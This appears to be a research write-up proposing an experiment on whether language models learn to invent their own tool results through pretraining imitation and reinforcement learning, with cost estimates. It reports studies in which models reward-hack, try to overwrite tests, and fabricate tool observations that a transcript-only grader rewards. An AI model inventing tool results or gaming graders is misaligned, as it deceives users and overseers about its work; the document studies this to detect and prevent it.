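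The researchers studied how often a model wrote a particular film quotation. To make it more likely, they fine-tuned the model on film quotations, with that quotation making up 20% of the examples. To make it less likely, they trained the model to avoid it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward any response that contained the quotation. The table gives the share of responses with the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

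| Model | Probability raised first | Model left unchanged | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The reward can reinforce only what the model writes during training. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, about a quarter of the groups contain the quotation at least once at a starting rate of 3.52%, but only about 4% do at 0.48%. Groups without the quotation provide no training signal because every attempt scores zero.

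Qwen2-7B ended at nearly 100% whether it started at 3.5% or 29%. If run-ons followed the same pattern, their rate in a finished model would be almost no guide to how common they were before reinforcement learning. But a model that never wrote observations before then would be unlikely to learn to write them from an all-or-nothing reward.

Partial credit can help a model learn behaviour it rarely produces at first. On one competition maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training that rewarded only the final answer, and 92.2% after training that also gave credit for correct intermediate steps. A grader that gave some credit for mentioning a source, more for quoting it and full credit for showing a search result might similarly teach a model to write its own tool observations, but nobody has tested this.

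Reinforcement learning can also damage behaviour learned in earlier training. Clay and colleagues took an Olmo 3 model after SFT and trained it with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. Its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%. Reinforcement learning could weaken a model's habit of stopping after a tool call in the same way.

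The quotation experiment rewarded the quotation itself, whereas in tool use a self-written observation is only one route to a rewarded answer. In a case closer to tool use, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on several collections of solved maths problems, each with its own format, and then rewarded only correct answers. Because the formats were recognisable, they could track which collection a model was imitating.

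During reinforcement learning, the models quickly settled on one format and mostly dropped the others. In one run, a model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM. It then switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, which gave more accurate answers. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and the TinyGSM format was still more accurate, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy fell.

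Reinforcement learning can amplify an inherited format even when another format earns more reward. Most runs favoured the more accurate format, but the exception matters for tool use because a rise in run-ons under a reward for correct answers wouldn't prove that inventing results had earned more reward than waiting for them.

The earlier stages also affect what reinforcement learning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to its intermediate checkpoints. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both the success rate of a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. After SFT, it still raised the single-attempt success rate but lowered the chance of a success in 32 attempts. A model that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement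 learning could therefore develop different tool habits from one that has first learned to stop after a call.

A model that almost never writes run-ons before reinforcement learning may still have inherited the skills they require. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes being able to produce a complete solution from being able to carry out its separate steps. A base model might be able to write a tool call, and to write a convincing search result when asked, but almost never write one after the other. Reinforcement learning might then combine the two skills. In Qu's experiments, though, models that could carry out every step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A few supervised examples of the combined steps were often enough to start learning. A few agent transcripts with the observations left in the loss might do the same for run-ons.

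### Documents that only describe a behaviour

In these experiments, the model had seen examples of the behaviour or could produce it by chance. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents that merely describe a behaviour could change what the model did.

Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. One set, with 149.9 million tokens, described a fictional world in which Claude often exploits its reward, and the other, with 92.3 million, described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained a demonstration. The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set for three passes, showed them a few examples of good behaviour, and then gave them tasks with an incentive to exaggerate or cut corners.

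| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents describing it as common | After documents describing it as absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in one series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The changes were in the expected direction in both models, but they weren't universal. The first set of documents didn't raise the rate in a model called L, and the second didn't lower it in the small model S. The scoring was also loose. One criterion was overly complex or pretentious language, which an innocent answer could easily contain.

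Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Some models tried to overwrite the tests for a programming task in 0.09% of cases after training on the first set of documents, compared with 0.02% without it. Post-training reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero, though milder effects sometimes remained.

An additional experiment by Hu and colleagues is more relevant to the strong form of the imitation hypothesis. They fine-tuned models until the models showed very little reward-seeking, then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. Afterward, models that had been trained on the first set of documents sought reward substantially more often than the others. Text can therefore leave a tendency that isn't visible after SFT but affects how the model behaves after reinforcement learning. A low run-on rate after SFT wouldn't rule out a similar tendency to write tool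 observations.

The documents in this experiment made claims about Claude, and the models behaved more like the Claude in those claims. Tool-use transcripts are different because they contain the pattern a model would imitate, not claims about the model. The experiment supports the general point that next-token training can change behavior without a reward, but its rates can't be used to predict how often a model would write its own tool observations. Articles complaining that language models invent tool results might also increase the habit, so an experiment on transcripts should control for them by including the same number in both versions of the training data.

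### Eight training runs from one design

None of these experiments changes both the transcripts and the reward. An experiment that did could start with one model architecture and vary three things.

The first experiment would vary the pretraining data. One version would include tool-use transcripts, with the observations included in the loss, and the other would replace them with the same amount of unrelated text. A simple script could generate each transcript from a question, a tool call, the result of a real lookup and the answer, so none would come from a model trained on reward. The second version should also leave out the printed output in notebooks, terminal logs and interpreter sessions, because it could teach the same pattern.

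The second variable is the loss mask in SFT. The model trained on each data version would go through SFT on the same tool-use examples in two separate runs, one with observations masked from the loss and one with them included, giving four models. The end-of-call token would count towards the loss in every run.

The third is the reward. Each of the four models would have two separate reinforcement learning runs. In one, the grader would give a point if the answer agreed with a result anywhere in the transcript. In the other, it would give a point only if the answer agreed with a result in the harness's log.

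Rewarding only correct answers would be a poor choice for the first grader. A model with a broken tool can wait for the error and then guess in its final answer, which scores as well as inventing an observation.

The graders also need some tasks with broken tools. In the earlier library example, six attempts wait for the tool and two write their own result. The harness runs the search only if the model emits the end-of-call token, and otherwise lets the model keep generating text.

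| | Grader reads only the transcript | Grader checks the harness's log |
|---|---|---|
| The search works | All eight attempts score 1, so training favours neither. | Six score 1 and two score 0, so training favours waiting. |
| The search is broken | Two score 1 and six score 0, so training favours inventing. | All eight score 0, so training favours neither. |

The researcher would measure the run-on rate and the probability of an observation label after pretraining, after SFT and after reinforcement learning, using the base-model procedure already described. The rate just before reinforcement learning is important because if SFT had removed run-ons entirely, neither grader would have anything to amplify, as with the lowered models in the quotation experiment. Shorter SFT would be better in that case.

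*PRIOR* (2026) used part of this design for a different question. It fine-tuned a model on three sets of 2,000 tool-use trajectories, which differed in the number of calls, and then trained all three versions with the same reinforcement learning and a reward for the final answer. The proposed experiment would also vary the reward.

### What the possible outcomes would show

| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
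|---|---|
| Before SFT, only the model trained on transcripts runs on | Imitating transcripts is enough, so the weak form is true. |
| Before SFT, both models run on | Other text also teaches the pattern, or the filtering missed some examples. |
| Before SFT, neither model runs on | The weak form fails for this model, this amount of data and these formats. |
| After SFT, run-ons are more common with observations in the loss | Training on the tool's side strengthens the habit or helps it survive. |
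| Run-ons rise only with the transcript grader, and only in models trained on transcripts | Reward amplifies the imitated habit, and the rise needs both. |
| Run-ons rise with the transcript grader in all four models | Reward can raise run-ons without transcripts in pretraining. |
| Run-ons rise by similar amounts with both graders | Reinforcement learning weakens stopping as a side effect. |
| Run-ons stay above zero but don't rise with either grader | The imitated habit survives without help from reward. |

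If run-ons rose in all four models, their starting rates would help show whether reward created the habit or amplified an existing one. A very low starting rate wouldn't prove that reward created it, because even the models pretrained without transcripts would have seen some in SFT.

Each version needs more than one run, because Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on some early checkpoints succeeded with one random seed and failed with another. If the final run-on rate had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between repeated runs, three runs of each version would give the estimated interaction between transcripts and reward a margin of error of about 5 points. Three runs of eight versions make 24 reinforcement learning runs, and repeating SFT or pretraining with new seeds would take additional compute.

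### The cost at small scale

Bansal and colleagues pretrained their 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. A common estimate of the computation is six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times 10^9 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 3 \times 10^{20}$$

A modern GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 210 hours for this, so pretraining on both versions of the data would take about 420 GPU-hours. SFT on a few thousand short examples would add little.

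Reinforcement learning would cost more. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that each run on a 7-billion-parameter model that could execute code finished within 24 hours on 64 accelerators, which is at most 1,536 accelerator-hours. If compute falls in proportion to model size, a run on a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 220 accelerator-hours, and 24 runs would take about 5,300. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the whole experiment would cost roughly $17,000.

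This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because accelerators differ in speed and tool tasks differ in length. It could well be too high, since the *PRIOR* experiments used only two GPUs per run for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also leaves out staff time and failed runs.

A result at this size might not hold for larger models. After pretraining on the same data, Zhao and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model ended up answering in code during reinforcement learning, while their 1-billion-parameter model ended up answering in ordinary language. Instead of repeating everything, a cheaper check could start from an existing 7-billion-parameter base model, add the transcripts or the replacement text in mid-training, and keep observations masked in SFT. With two graders, this would require four reinforcement learning runs, which would take at most about 6,100 accelerator-hours and cost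 at most about $18,000 at the same price, plus the cost of mid-training.
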